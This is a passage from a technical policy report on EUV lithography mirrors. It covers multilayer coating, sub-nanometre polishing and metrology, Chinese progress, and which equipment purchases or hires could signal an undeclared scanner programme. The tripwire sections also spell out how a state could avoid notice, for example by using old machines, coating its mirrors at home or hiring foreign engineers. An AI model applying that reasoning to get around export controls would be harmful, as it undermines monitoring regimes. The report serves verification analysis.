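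optiX fab, a company in Jena that grew out of Fraunhofer IOF, has coated a collector with this kind of grading. It was 662 mm across, and light struck it at 6 degrees in the centre and 36.5 degrees at the edge. According to Bühler's *optiX fab*, a profile by the company that supplies the coating machines, the period rose from 6.883 to 8.459 nm with an error of less than 0.01 nm anywhere. The recipe took a year to develop.

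Grading a coating across the mirror's surface cannot help when a single spot receives light from many angles at once. An ordinary coating accepts a range of about 9 degrees, and mirrors for a larger numerical aperture may need more. Yakshin and colleagues studied coatings whose period changes with depth, so that light arriving at different angles reflects from different depths. For a range of 18 degrees, they calculated an average reflectivity of 61 per cent with perfect boundaries between layers and 54 per cent with silicide at the boundaries. A wide-angle coating therefore reflects much less light than an ordinary one.

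### How a coating changes the mirror's shape

Thickness errors matter even more for shape than for colour. Fifty layer pairs, each 7 nm thick, make a stack 350 nm high. If the pairs are 0.1 per cent too thick at one place, the top of the stack there is 0.35 nm too high, while the total figure error of a production mirror has to stay below about 0.05 nm.

Coaters can meet such a limit only because some of the thickness error is harmless. A coating that is too thick by the same amount everywhere doesn't change the mirror's shape, and alignment can correct much of a smooth change in thickness from centre to edge. In 2001 the coatings made at Livermore added about 0.1 nm to the figure error, and the laboratory's target for commercial scanners was 0.025 nm.

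Stress in the coating also bends the mirror's glass body. Sputtered layers tend to push outwards, like a sheet slightly too large for the surface it is glued to. A 350 nm coating with a stress of 400 megapascals would bow a glass body 60 cm across and 10 cm thick by roughly 45 nm, about 900 times the allowance for figure error. Most of this bow is a simple change of curvature, which the polisher can allow for in advance if the stress is the same every time.

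Barrier layers can offset part of the stress, according to *Structural and Thermal Stability of B4C/Ru Multilayers with Carbon Barrier Layers* (2025), although that paper covers boron carbide and ruthenium, not molybdenum and silicon.

### Heat and oxidation

A coating must also survive the heat inside the scanner, which speeds up the mixing of its layers, especially on the collector. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Thickness Control and Thermal Stability of Large-Diameter Mo/Si Multilayer Films*, heated coatings to 300°C for two hours. The plain coating's reflectivity fell from 64.4 to 55.4 per cent, and its peak wavelength moved by 0.51 nm, about the full width of the band. With carbon barriers on both boundaries, the coating lost only 1.8 per cent and the peak moved by 0.02 nm.

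Water vapour is another threat, because EUV light makes it oxidise the surface. Bajt and colleagues capped their coatings with ruthenium, separated from the last silicon layer by boron carbide. In place of EUV light, they fired electrons at the surface in water vapour for four and a half hours, and measured no loss of reflectivity. They acknowledged that the test was short compared with the five years a projection mirror was supposed to last. optiX fab (2013) later reported that better caps had greatly lengthened the life of collectors. The company also strips worn coatings from used collectors and applies new ones.

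### Three ways to lay down the layers

Most coaters use magnetron sputtering. An electric field turns a little argon in a vacuum chamber into a plasma, and magnets hold the plasma close to a plate of molybdenum or silicon, called the target. Argon ions knock atoms out of the target, and the atoms settle on the mirror. In Livermore's machine, the mirrors hung face down from a platter that carried them over each target in turn. The speed of the platter set the thickness of each layer. A run took less than an hour, and the laboratory could easily do two a day.

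A coater can grade the period by changing the speed at which the mirror passes over the target, which requires very accurate machinery. The alternative, a shadow mask, is a shaped plate that blocks some of the atoms and is simpler to build.

In ion beam sputtering, a separate gun fires ions at the target, so the mirror sits away from the plasma. *Thin Film Deposition Using Energetic Ions* reports that this method gives smoother layers, less mixing and less stress. It has been especially useful for mask blanks, which can tolerate far fewer defects than mirrors.

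The third method heats the material with an electron beam until it evaporates. The FOM group used it alongside magnetron sputtering, and treated the growing layers with ion beams or plasma. Louis's doctoral thesis, *Physics and technology development of multilayer EUV reflective optics* (2012), describes several generations of machines the group designed over two decades. The group coated optical components for the first two generations of EUV machines from ASML and Zeiss.

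Inspectors who watch for only one kind of machine could therefore miss a programme that uses another. The FOM group also shows that a capable laboratory can design its own machine.

None of these methods produces a good mirror on the first attempt. optiX fab makes a dummy of each mirror, mounts small samples on it at chosen points, coats it and measures the samples. It repeats this 10 to 100 times before coating the real mirror, and developing a recipe can take up to two years. Torsten Feigl, its chief executive, says the company now controls layer thickness to within 1 to 3 picometres (thousandths of a nanometre). An error of 3 picometres in every pair would total 0.15 nm over fifty pairs.

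### Measuring the result

A reflectometer shines a narrow beam of known wavelength onto the mirror and compares the reflected light with the incoming light. Repeating this at many wavelengths and places maps the coating's peak reflectivity and period.

The best instruments use light from a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons emit a steady, very pure beam. Livermore used an instrument at Berkeley that measured reflectivity repeatably to within 0.2 per cent and wavelength with a precision of 0.002 nm. Tarrio, Grantham and colleagues (2003), in *Towards High Accuracy Reflectometry for Extreme-Ultraviolet Lithography*, put the wavelength precision required for scanner mirrors at 0.001 nm, which would reveal an error of half a picometre in the period. Their instrument, at the US standards agency, measured reflectivity with a repeatability of 0.1 per cent but still needed an upgrade to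 its wavelength control.

optiX fab does not own a synchrotron either. It sends finished mirrors to Germany's national metrology institute in Berlin, which measures them before the company ships them to customers.

Much of the work can be done with X-rays instead of EUV light. X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nm reflect from the layers in a pattern that gives the period. Livermore calibrated its machine with an ordinary X-ray diffractometer, of the kind found in thousands of materials laboratories. Small plasma sources can provide EUV light for the final check. Fraunhofer IOF's *EUV/XUV Coatings* describes a laboratory reflectometer that uses one.

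### Published results from China

The main public results come from Tongji University in Shanghai and from the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

*Comparative Study on Microstructure of Mo/Si Multilayers Deposited on Large Curved Mirror* (2023), from Tongji University, describes a 50-pair coating for a curved mirror 200 mm across. The researchers mounted silicon wafers on a dummy mirror and corrected the thickness with a shadow mask. The period stayed within 0.3 per cent of its target everywhere, and the coating reflected about 65 per cent of the light. Liu and colleagues, also at Tongji, extended the method to 300 mm, with errors of up to 0.45 per cent. Their best coating, which had a carbon barrier at one of the two types of boundary between molybdenum and silicon, reflected 66.4 per cent.

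| Coater | Year | Reflectivity near 13.5 nm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Livermore (Bajt and colleagues) | 2001 | 70.0% |
| FOM, with Zeiss | 2005–2010 | up to 69.5% |
| Fraunhofer IWS | 2015 | 70.75% |
| Fraunhofer IOF | 2016 | 69.9% |
| optiX fab (Bühler) | about 2023 | over 70% |
| Rigaku, routine | undated | 66.5–67.5% |
| Tongji (Liu and colleagues), plain | 2024 | 64.4% |
| Tongji (Liu and colleagues), with carbon | 2024 | 66.4% |

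Tongji's best reflectivity is close to what Rigaku routinely delivers. Eleven reflections at 66.4 per cent would pass a little over half as much light as eleven at 70 per cent, so a scanner with these coatings would work, but more slowly.

Uniformity is a bigger obstacle. In a 350 nm stack, a thickness error of 0.3 per cent changes the surface height by about 1 nm, and an error of 0.45 per cent changes it by about 1.6 nm. Either would spoil a projection mirror unless most of the error was smooth enough to correct. But Liu and colleagues were working on light-source mirrors, which only have to gather light and can be much less exact.

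Changchun has published a better result. The 2023 Tongji paper cites work by Yu and colleagues, who coated a steeply curved mirror with a usable width of 184 mm. They used a rotating stage instead of a mask and kept the error below 0.09 per cent. An error of 0.09 per cent is about 0.3 nm of height, which is close to the 0.2 nm allowance at the diffraction limit but well above the limit for production. The work dates from 2015, so the institute has had more than ten years to improve on it.

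Changchun researchers have also made wide-angle coatings. *Design and fabrication of robust broadband extreme ultraviolet multilayers* (2018) describes a way to choose layer thicknesses so that small errors in the coating machine have little effect on the coating's performance. A group whose machine is less accurate than a German one can therefore partly compensate in software.

Both institutes can measure their coatings in China, at the synchrotron in Hefei. For the 2023 paper, Tongji scanned the wavelength there in steps of 0.015 nm, much coarser than the 0.001 nm that Tarrio and colleagues called for. However, fitting a curve through the points locates the peak to within less than one step.

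### Which purchase could serve as a warning

Every EUV scanner needs coated mirrors, so the coating passes the first of the four tests for a procurement tripwire. Molybdenum and silicon fail the other three because factories and laboratories all over the world buy them.

A coating machine is more distinctive. Bühler's NESSY, a magnetron machine for coating EUV mirrors, weighs 12 tonnes. Fraunhofer IOF lists three, delivered between 2003 and 2013, and optiX fab has four. An order from an unknown buyer would attract attention at Bühler.

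But the buyer might have a legitimate use for the coating machine. optiX fab has used its machines to coat a mirror for the European Space Agency's Solar Orbiter, and it made a 2,000-layer coating for a customer working at a wavelength of 2.745 nm. A space agency or a synchrotron could want a machine for the same purposes. A state could also enlarge a machine it already has instead of buying one. Tongji and Changchun already coat mirrors of 184 to 300 mm, and Bühler says that lithography needs mirrors more than half a metre across. Building a bigger chamber would be difficult, but a state with several coating laboratories could probably do it.

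One machine might also be enough for a whole programme. Each of a scanner's eleven mirrors, including the collector, needs its own coating recipe. If each recipe takes 10 to 100 test runs, developing all eleven would take between two months and a year and a half at two runs a day, the rate Livermore reported for small mirrors. Coating the 440 mirrors for forty weak scanners would take another 220 days. Large mirrors would probably take longer, but even at half the speed a single machine could finish in about four years. Inspectors would then have only one purchase to notice, and the state could make it before any agreement began.

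The workshop could also be small. When Bühler profiled optiX fab, the company had twelve employees in an old factory building but had made more than 21,000 mirrors since 2013.

Buying a reflectometer is weaker evidence of an undeclared scanner than buying the coating machine. China has a suitable instrument at Hefei, where work on lithography mirrors would be hard to distinguish from work on astronomical mirrors. A laboratory reflectometer needs far less light than a scanner, so even the 15-watt Chinese source described by Li, with a claimed 90 per cent of local parts, would be more than bright enough. Demand for such instruments is also growing for ordinary reasons. In August 2026, TMTPost's *国产量检测要开始用EUV了* (Chinese measurement and inspection tools are about to start using EUV) reported that the chip industry was starting to use 13.5 nm light in its measuring tools.

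The remaining possibility is that a state polishes its own mirrors and pays a foreign company to coat them. An order for small mirrors would not stand out among the many others. Edmund Optics (2025) sells flat molybdenum-silicon mirrors 25 mm across from stock for about €2,600 each and suggests them for imaging experiments and materials research. *10 years of EUV multilayer design, fabrication, and characterization* (Feigl, Perske and colleagues, 2023) gives optiX fab's total as more than 23,000 mirrors, with universities and synchrotrons among the customers.

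In an order to coat a set of projection mirrors, each mirror would be large and curved, and the reflectivity of all of them would have to peak at the same wavelength. The customer would have to tell the coating company the shape of each mirror and the angle at which light strikes every part of it, which would reveal much of the scanner's optical design. Very few companies could do this work, and hardly anyone except a scanner maker would order it.

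That makes a commissioned set the clearest warning sign that coatings can provide, but only an impatient or careless state would commission one. A state could keep its design secret by coating the mirrors at home, though its scanner would lose perhaps half its light. It would be more tempted to go abroad for the projection mirrors than for the collector, because their coatings must be much more uniform. Repairs could also expose a state that had obtained foreign collectors, since it might send them back for recoating when they wore out if its own laboratories could not do the work.

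## Polishing and measuring to a fraction of a nanometre

A multilayer coating copies the surface beneath it, so the glass must have the right shape before it is coated. Many workshops own machines that can remove a few nanometres of glass from a chosen spot. Instruments that can show where the glass is 0.05 nm too high are much rarer, and workshops need them to correct errors that small.

### Errors at three scales

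The effect of a surface error depends on its width. Figure errors are bumps and hollows from several millimetres across to the full width of the mirror. They distort the wavefront, which blurs the printed pattern or shifts it sideways.

Mid-spatial roughness consists of ripples between a few micrometres and a few millimetres wide. It scatters light through small angles, so the light still reaches the wafer but lands in the wrong part of the image. This stray light, called flare, brightens the gaps between the lines. High-spatial roughness is finer and scatters light so widely that the light misses the image, which makes the mirror less reflective. *Ultra-high accuracy optical testing* (Goldberg, Naulleau and colleagues, 2005) sets the limits of the mid-spatial range at about 5 micrometres and 5 millimetres, though other groups use different limits.

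For light that arrives nearly head-on, roughness with an rms height σ scatters a share of roughly

(4πσ / λ)²

of the light. Lowisch, Kürz and colleagues (2007), in *Optics for EUV Lithography*, a talk from Zeiss, reported a mirror with a mid-spatial roughness of 0.13 nm. By this formula it would scatter 1.5 per cent of the light, and six such mirrors would scatter nearly 9 per cent. (Zeiss expected flare of less than 8 per cent for its test pattern.) With a roughness of 0.3 nm, six mirrors would scatter more than a third of the light. The same surface would scatter about 200 times less light at 193 nm, so a workshop that makes excellent DUV optics may never have needed to polish this smoothly.

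Published values exist for a few EUV mirrors. In an earlier Zeiss talk, Kürz (2000) reported values for an unfinished mirror for a small research tool. SEMATECH (2013), an American chip-industry consortium, reported on a development mirror for a later tool of the same kind. *High NA EUV optics* (Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues, 2021) gives the figure target for High-NA mirrors and the roughness of one of them after polishing.

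| Mirror | Year | Figure error | Mid-spatial roughness | High-spatial roughness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeiss, research tool, unfinished | 2000 | 0.35 nm | 0.25 nm | 0.45 nm |
| Zeiss, best mirror at the time | 2007 | 0.04 nm | 0.13 nm | 0.07 nm |
| SEMATECH, development mirror | 2013 | 0.10 nm | met specification | met specification |
| Zeiss, High-NA | 2021 | target under 0.03 nm | 0.04–0.06 nm | – |

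Roughness values are comparable only if they cover the same range of ripple widths. The mid-spatial roughness of the 2007 mirror was 0.13 nm over a range in which the widest ripples were about 40,000 times as wide as the narrowest, but 0.06 nm over a range in which they were 1,000 times as wide. The High-NA mirror's improvement may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

*ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, 2022) reported that the first High-NA mirrors had met their final specification by June 2022. *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) reported only that Zeiss controlled the mirrors' surface figure to better than 0.1 nm.

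### From a measurement to a corrected surface

Zeiss grinds a mirror, polishes it, corrects it with an ion beam and coats it. Zeiss repeats the polishing and correction because no tool removes exactly the right amount of glass the first time. One High-NA mirror still had an error of 0.5 nm after the first round and went through several more.

Engineers start each round by measuring the mirror's height at many points. They subtract the design shape to get a map of the errors. Most finishing tools can only remove glass, so the engineers lower the whole target surface slightly until every point on the mirror is above it. The difference between the mirror and this lowered target is the removal map.

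A computer then works out how long the tool should stay over each point, which is called the dwell time. Suppose a stationary tool removes glass at a rate R, which is highest at the centre of its spot and falls off towards the edge. The total removal is then

removal map = R ∗ t,

where t is the dwell time at each point and ∗ stands for convolution. In a convolution, the computer adds up many copies of the tool's spot, each centred on a different point and multiplied by the time spent there. To find t, it has to solve this equation backwards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *RIFTA*, wrote an algorithm for this at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Its dwell times must never be negative, must reproduce the removal map and should add up to as short a run as possible.

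The tool then sweeps across the mirror, slowly over high areas and quickly over low ones, and the mirror is measured again.

A tool cannot correct errors much narrower than its spot. Suppose a workshop uses a bell-shaped ion beam, 10 mm wide at half its peak strength, to lower the height of a ripple by 1 nm. If the crests are 20 mm apart, the beam has to remove an average of 2.4 nm from the whole surface, because some of it always falls into the troughs. For crests 10 mm apart it has to remove 35 nm, and for crests 5 mm apart about 1.5 millimetres, which is far too much to be practical.

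A narrower beam can correct finer errors, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *Process Optimization Based on Analysis of Dynamic and Static Performance Requirements* that narrowing it below a certain diameter brought no further improvement. They suspect that the machine's movements were the cause.

### The finishing methods and how they conflict

Magnetorheological finishing uses a slurry that contains abrasive and magnetic particles. A rotating wheel carries the slurry past the mirror, and a magnetic field stiffens it. The machine adjusts the field to control how hard the slurry presses and how much glass it removes. In 2007, Zeiss used this method for fast corrections and an ion beam for the final, atomic-level ones.

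In ion beam figuring, a gun in a vacuum chamber fires ions, usually argon, at the mirror to knock atoms out of the glass. *Ion beam figuring for X-ray mirrors* (Shurvinton, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review from Britain's Diamond Light Source, gives typical removal rates of a few nanometres per second. At 3 nm per second, a 10 mm beam would take two to three hours to remove 10 nm from a mirror 60 cm across. No tool touches the glass, and unlike polishing wheels and pads, the beam works as well at the edge of the mirror as in the middle. The review lists both ULE and Zerodur as suitable materials.

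Ultra-smooth polishing reduces roughness, often aided by a chemical reaction between the slurry and the surface. It can bring the roughness of silicon below 0.1 nm, but it does not follow an error map, so it can worsen the figure. Elastic emission machining, which directs a narrow jet of slurry at the surface, can correct the figure and smooth the surface at the same time. However, it may remove less than a nanometre per second, so a run can last tens of hours, and the slurry's temperature and composition have to stay constant throughout.

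Improving a surface at one spatial scale often worsens it at another. *A Novel High-Precision Workpiece Self-Positioning Method for Improving the Convergence Ratio*, a paper on magnetorheological finishing, warns that repeated passes along the same path degrade the mid-spatial texture. After a certain point, the figure error can stop shrinking or grow.

Wang, Wu and colleagues at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics found that ion beam figuring had damaged a very smooth silicon surface (*Application of Flow Field Analysis in Ion Beam Figuring for Ultra-Smooth Machining*, 2022). They traced the damage to dirt that settled on the silicon while pumps were emptying the chamber.

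The unfinished Zeiss mirror from 2000 had a figure error of 0.35 nm, which already met the specification for the tool's first set of mirrors. Its high-spatial-frequency roughness was 0.45 nm, while the specification for the second set was 0.10 nm. Kürz called meeting all three specifications at once a challenge. Some researchers are now trying to correct errors at several scales in one step. In *Oblique-pulse ion beams achieve cross-scale synchronized correction and ultra-smooth surfaces*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) fire short ion pulses at an angle at thin silicon mirrors for X-ray telescopes.

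### How a measuring error ends up in the glass

Each polishing pass brings the mirror closer to the shape that the instrument measures as correct, so any fixed error in the instrument ends up in the glass. Suppose a mirror starts with a figure error of 10 nm, and each pass removes 80 per cent of the measured error. Suppose also that the instrument adds the same false pattern of bumps, with an rms height of 0.25 nm, to every measurement.

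| Passes | Error displayed | True error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 nm | 10.0 nm |
| 1 | 2.0 nm | 2.0 nm |
| 2 | 0.40 nm | 0.47 nm |
| 3 | 0.08 nm | 0.26 nm |
| 4 | 0.02 nm | 0.25 nm |
| 5 | 0.003 nm | 0.25 nm |

After five passes the mirror looks almost perfect on the screen. In reality it has hollows wherever the instrument displayed bumps that did not exist. If e is the true error at some point and m is the false height there, each pass changes e to 0.2e − 0.8m, which settles at e = −m. Further passes make no difference. (Random noise would stop the displayed error from falling quite so low, but averaging many measurements reduces noise. It does nothing about a fixed error.)

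Six mirrors with undetected errors of 0.25 nm each would produce a wavefront error of about 1.2 nm, more than the 0.96 nm allowed at the diffraction limit. A workshop making production mirrors needs a measuring instrument with fixed errors below 0.05 nm.

### Measuring a mirror that is not a sphere

An interferometer splits light into two waves, reflects one from the mirror and recombines it with the other, the reference wave. The camera records a bright patch where the crests of the two waves coincide and a dark one where crests meet troughs. The instrument can measure height differences thousands of times smaller than the wavelength by shifting one wave in small steps and recording how each pixel brightens and dims.

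A spherical mirror is easy to measure, because light spreading from the centre of the sphere hits the surface at right angles everywhere and returns along its own path. EUV mirrors are aspheric and depart from the nearest sphere by several micrometres. With green light, every 266 nm of departure adds another bright and dark fringe, so a 6-micrometre departure produces more than twenty fringes even if the mirror's shape is perfect.

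One solution is to put an extra optical element in the beam that bends the light to match the design shape, so that a perfect mirror produces no fringes. The element is often a computer-generated hologram, a glass plate with a calculated pattern of fine lines that diffract the light into the required wave. TranSpread's *Accuracy verification methodology for CGH used for testing ultra-large aperture mirrors* (2024) describes the weakness of this method, which is that there are few independent ways to check the hologram. Any error in the hologram will lead to an error in the mirror. The American firm Perkin-Elmer polished the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope very accurately to the wrong shape because a lens in the test optics was 1.3 mm out of place.

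The alternative is to make a reference wave that needs no checking. Light that passes through a hole about as wide as its wavelength spreads out as an almost perfect sphere, whatever the quality of the optics in front of the hole. Sommargren, Phillion and Campbell built such an instrument at Lawrence Livermore, using the end of an optical fibre in place of the hole (*Sub-nanometer Interferometry for Aspheric Mirror Fabrication*, 1999). They calculated that the wave would depart from a true sphere by less than a millionth of a wavelength.

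The Livermore instrument sends two pulses of green light down the fibre, one slightly after the other. The first pulse spreads out to the mirror, reflects back to the fibre's tip and bounces off a thin metal coating there. At that moment the second pulse emerges as the reference wave, and the two travel together to a camera. Stray reflections arrive at other times, so they add background light but no false fringes.

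Because the reference wave was nearly perfect, the largest errors came from the lens in front of the camera. The two waves pass through slightly different parts of that lens, so flaws typical of commercial lenses would add an error of 0.21 nm to the measured shape of the mirror. Distortion was worse, because if the lens misplaced points at the edge of the image by 0.1 per cent, the computer would compare each point of the mirror with the wrong part of the design, and the polisher would put an error of 0.60 nm into the glass. Sommargren and colleagues corrected for distortion by imaging a grid of marks on a substitute mirror. Later versions of the instrument at Livermore removed the lens and used a computer to trace the recorded wave back to the mirror.

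Gravity also distorts the measurement. A glass disc 60 cm across and 10 cm thick, supported at its rim, sags by about 200 nm in the middle, which is 4,000 times the figure error allowed in a production mirror. Engineers can calculate most of the sag, but the surest way to avoid an error is to hold the mirror exactly as the scanner will hold it. They can also rotate the mirror on its mount and measure it again to separate errors in the glass, which rotate with the mirror, from errors caused by the instrument or the supports, which don't. This method can't separate errors that are the same all the way round, such as a dip in the centre.

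### Testing with EUV light

Visible light cannot show how a finished coating will affect EUV light, which penetrates the layers before it reflects. Goldberg and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, therefore tested assembled optics with EUV light from a synchrotron. A pinhole produced a clean wave that passed through the optics, and a grating split it into two beams. One beam passed through a window and kept the errors introduced by the optics, while a second pinhole filtered the other into a clean reference wave. The sharpest optics required pinholes 25 to 35 nm wide, which the group drilled with an electron beam.

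The pinhole method works only if the mirrors are already well aligned, because otherwise they do not focus enough light onto the second hole. For earlier stages, the group used a shearing interferometer, which compares a wave with a slightly shifted copy of itself.

These tests can catch errors missed when the mirrors were measured individually. A state without a very accurate instrument for measuring single mirrors could in principle assemble its optics, find the remaining errors with EUV light and polish some of them out. It would have to strip and recoat the mirrors each time, and the test would not directly show which mirror was at fault. China has its own synchrotrons, so it would not need to send the optics abroad for testing.

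### Repeatable is not the same as accurate

Repeatability is how closely an instrument's repeated measurements agree, and accuracy is how close they are to the true value. Zeiss's interferometer in 2000 had a precision of 0.061 nm and an estimated accuracy of 0.15 nm. By 2007 Zeiss had reduced the random error, a measure of repeatability, to 0.012 nm with the mirror left in place, or 0.020 nm including errors from readjusting the mirror.

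Accuracy is much harder to establish because nobody has a perfect mirror to compare with. The usual approach is to measure the same mirror with different instruments. Livermore and the company that polished one of its mirrors each measured that mirror with an instrument of Sommargren's design and got figure errors of 0.55 and 0.44 nm. Livermore estimated that the design was accurate to about 0.25 nm. Goldberg and colleagues later compared visible-light and EUV measurements of the same optics, and the wavefronts agreed to about 0.25 nm at best. Their two EUV methods agreed to about 0.1 nm.

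*Phase-shifting Point Diffraction Interferometer (PSPDI) utilizing nearly perfect spherical wavefront* describes a similar instrument that its builders have used on EUV projection optics. The instrument's results differed from those of another kind of interferometer by 0.16 nm. That agreement is good enough for work near the diffraction limit, but it doesn't show that the instrument is accurate enough for production mirrors.

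### Who makes the machines

Germany has been the centre of commercial ion beam figuring. Shurvinton and colleagues trace it to a collaboration between research institutes in Leipzig and two companies, Nanotechnologie Leipzig and Neue Technologien (NTG), which produced machines for optics up to 700 mm across. Demand for EUV lithography mirrors drove much of that work. QED Technologies, in New York State, is the best-known maker of magnetorheological machines.

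Zygo, another American company, sells interferometers to optics workshops around the world and also makes EUV mirrors. Laser Focus World's *High-NA EUV optics are on their way* names Zygo as responsible for making and measuring the mirrors of a two-mirror research tool. The article adds that strongly aspheric mirrors need more fabrication steps.

Laboratories can build their own ion beam machines, as Diamond Light Source and the American synchrotrons at Brookhaven and Argonne have done. *Sub-nanometre quality X-ray mirrors created using ion beam figuring* (Majhi, Shurvinton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Diamond's machine has produced mirrors with height errors below a nanometre. Synchrotrons have good reason to build such machines, because they need very accurate X-ray mirrors and already own instruments to measure them.

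The beam does not have to be positioned as precisely as the results suggest. If the required removal changes by 1 nm over each millimetre of the surface, a beam that is 0.05 mm out of place causes an error of only 0.05 nm. Wang, Hu and colleagues list positioning errors of about 0.05 mm for the scanning axes of their machine. Accurate positioning matters more when the mirror arrives with large or steep errors.

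### What Chinese groups have published

Wang, Hu and colleagues work with Yifan Dai at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha. NUDT described an ion beam machine as early as 2007. The group's 2022 paper mentions EUV lithography optics as a goal, but the group tested its method only on flat surfaces with a small circular aperture. The group had not yet solved the problem of mid- and high-spatial-frequency errors, partly because electric currents in the machine could make the tool vibrate.

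Wang, Dai and colleagues (2022), from the same group, calculated in *Study on the relationship between motion accuracy and optical surface accuracy* that their approach could bring a curved mirror's surface below 0.3 nm on a three-axis machine if the mirror was already close to the right shape. NUDT also works on magnetorheological finishing. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Research on the Magnetorheological Finishing Technology of a High-Steepness Optical Element*, describe a way to finish aspheres too steep for the machine's normal range of movement.

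The lowest figure error in these Chinese publications is 0.332 nm, on a flat ULE mirror 100 mm across. It comes from *细束径离子束变去除函数加工工艺及补偿*, a paper on figuring with narrow ion beams that seems to date from 2026. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2024) reached 0.552 nm on a silicon mirror in *Ultra-precision intelligent modification strategy of pulsed ion beam for optical components*.

An error of 0.332 nm is about seven times the allowance for a production mirror. Six mirrors with this error would together have a wavefront error of 1.6 nm, and a point of light would keep about 56 per cent of its ideal brightness. The error is, however, just within the 0.34 nm allowed for each mirror of a two-mirror research tool. The comparison makes the Chinese result look better than it is, because a small flat mirror is much easier to polish and measure than a large asphere.

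Published errors on large aspheres are far greater. *Process Chain for Ultra-Precision and High-Efficiency Manufacturing* (2023) describes a silicon carbide mirror 460 mm across with a figure error of 7.42 nm and a roughness of 0.33 nm after three cycles of magnetorheological finishing. It was not an EUV lithography mirror, and its makers may have had no reason to reduce the errors further.

The Changchun institute has long experience with large mirrors for telescopes and satellites. Its director, Zhang Xuejun, gave a talk at a 2026 conference of the Chinese Optical Society (中国光学学会, 2026) on making them with robot arms. The arms carry polishing and magnetorheological tools, and Zhang said they achieve nanometre-level accuracy on aspheric and freeform optics at a reasonable cost. EUV mirrors would still need the ion beam afterwards, but cheap robots could help a programme that needed hundreds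 of mirrors by bringing each one close to its final shape before the slow corrections began.

None of these publications demonstrates a large aspheric mirror of EUV quality. This is weak evidence that China cannot make one, because a group that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret, and the NUDT papers describe methods more often than finished lithography optics. The publications do show that Chinese laboratories can build the finishing machines and, through repeated polishing and measurement, finish easy shapes to a few tenths of a nanometre.

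### Machines

Every EUV scanner needs mirrors corrected to a fraction of a nanometre, so the machines that finish them pass the first of the four tests for a tripwire. They fail the second in China, where NUDT and Tongji University both have their own ion beam systems. Few companies sell such machines, but this matters little if a state can build them.

Ion beam figuring also has many innocent buyers, including synchrotrons, telescope makers and ordinary optics companies. *High Flatness Optics*, a brochure from the Chinese supplier CASTECH, advertises ion beam figuring to any customer for parts of up to 300 mm. An order for a machine that could hold a strongly curved mirror 60 cm across would stand out more, but it might also come from an observatory.

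A few ion beam figuring machines could figure all the mirrors a programme needs, so inspectors would have at most a handful of purchases to find. Even a programme with forty slow scanners would need only 240 projection mirrors, though all would have to be of full quality. If each mirror took ten rounds of figuring and a machine completed one round a day, one machine would need about six and a half years and three machines a little over two.

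Those purchases may also be years old. A machine bought for satellite optics in 2015 can work on scanner mirrors in 2030 without any new order. Suppliers could still learn that a machine was in heavy use, though not what it was being used for, because ion guns wear out and a foreign-made machine may need spare parts or a visit from the maker.

### Instruments

The purchase of an instrument that can measure large aspheres to 0.05 nm is a useful warning sign, because an EUV programme cannot do without one and hardly any innocent buyer needs that accuracy across such a large mirror. Ordinary interferometers are too widely used to serve this purpose, since thousands of laboratories and workshops want them. There is no public proof that China can build an instrument with the required accuracy.

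There may be no ready-made measuring instruments whose purchase could be tracked. Livermore and Berkeley designed their own, and Zeiss built dedicated measuring facilities for High-NA mirrors. A newcomer would probably have to do the same, using lasers, cameras and vacuum chambers that have many other uses.

A computer-generated hologram is the most revealing part an undeclared scanner programme might order. Its pattern encodes the shape of the mirror it tests, so a supplier who received orders for a set of six could work out much of the design of the projection optics. However, a state with a good mask-making industry could write the patterns domestically.

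### Know-how

The scarcest input is experience in finding an instrument's systematic errors and choosing which tool to use next. Much of the theory is public, including the dwell-time algorithms and the designs of the pinhole interferometers. Cooperation between civilian laboratories also spreads some of the practical knowledge. The Diamond paper, for example, has a co-author affiliated with Tongji.

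Practical skill at the level of 0.05 nm is concentrated in a few companies, above all Zeiss. A state that lacked it could pay a foreign company to finish and certify its mirrors, but that would reveal the optical design, as would ordering the coatings abroad. Hiring people who have done the work would be safer. Since October 2022, US export rules have required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before they support advanced chip production in China, and the rules now also cover work on chipmaking equipment. Some American staff at Chinese firms stopped work or left as a result. But the rules would not cover most of Zeiss's engineers in Germany, and hiring them would not appear in shipping records. The best chance of a warning would be a former employer noticing that several of its measurement specialists had left for the same place.

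## Who has built complete EUV optics, and how long it took

Three groups have built EUV projection optics that could print a full-size chip pattern: a team of American national laboratories, Nikon in Japan and Zeiss in Germany. A few others have built or bought optics for small research tools. Several of these optics reached the diffraction limit, but only Zeiss went on to make them in quantity.

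### The American laboratories and their suppliers

In 1997 chipmakers including Intel, Motorola and AMD founded a consortium to pay three national laboratories (Livermore, Berkeley and Sandia) to develop EUV lithography. The laboratories designed the optics and coated and measured the mirrors, but an outside workshop polished them.

That workshop already had experience. *Projection Optics for Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUVL) Microfield Exposure Tools (METs)* (Glatzel, Ashworth and colleagues, 2013) lists a demonstration mirror for AT&T in 1993 and three-mirror systems for the Japanese telephone company NTT in 1994, Sandia in 1995 and the Himeji Institute of Technology in 1997. It credits these to Zygo, along with the mirrors for the laboratories' full-size prototype. Soufli and colleagues credit the prototype's mirrors to a company called ASML Optics, but the two names probably refer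 to one workshop in Richmond, California, under different owners.

The laboratories' first camera, the 10X microstepper, had two mirrors and a numerical aperture (NA) of only 0.088, and it printed a field less than 0.3 mm across. In late 1998 it received better mirrors with figure errors of nearly 0.4 nm. Two such mirrors would normally produce a wavefront error of about 1.1 nm, but the builders reduced it to 0.6 nm by rotating one mirror against the other until their errors partly cancelled. In 1999 the camera printed lines 70 nm wide.

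The full-size prototype, the Engineering Test Stand, had four projection mirrors and an NA of 0.1. It projected an arc 26 mm wide and scanned it across the wafer. *System integration and performance of the EUV engineering test stand* (Tichenor, Ray-Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2001) reports that the mirrors' errors had to be three to five times smaller than the best achieved by 1996. Livermore built an interferometer for each of the four mirrors and installed a matching set at the workshop.

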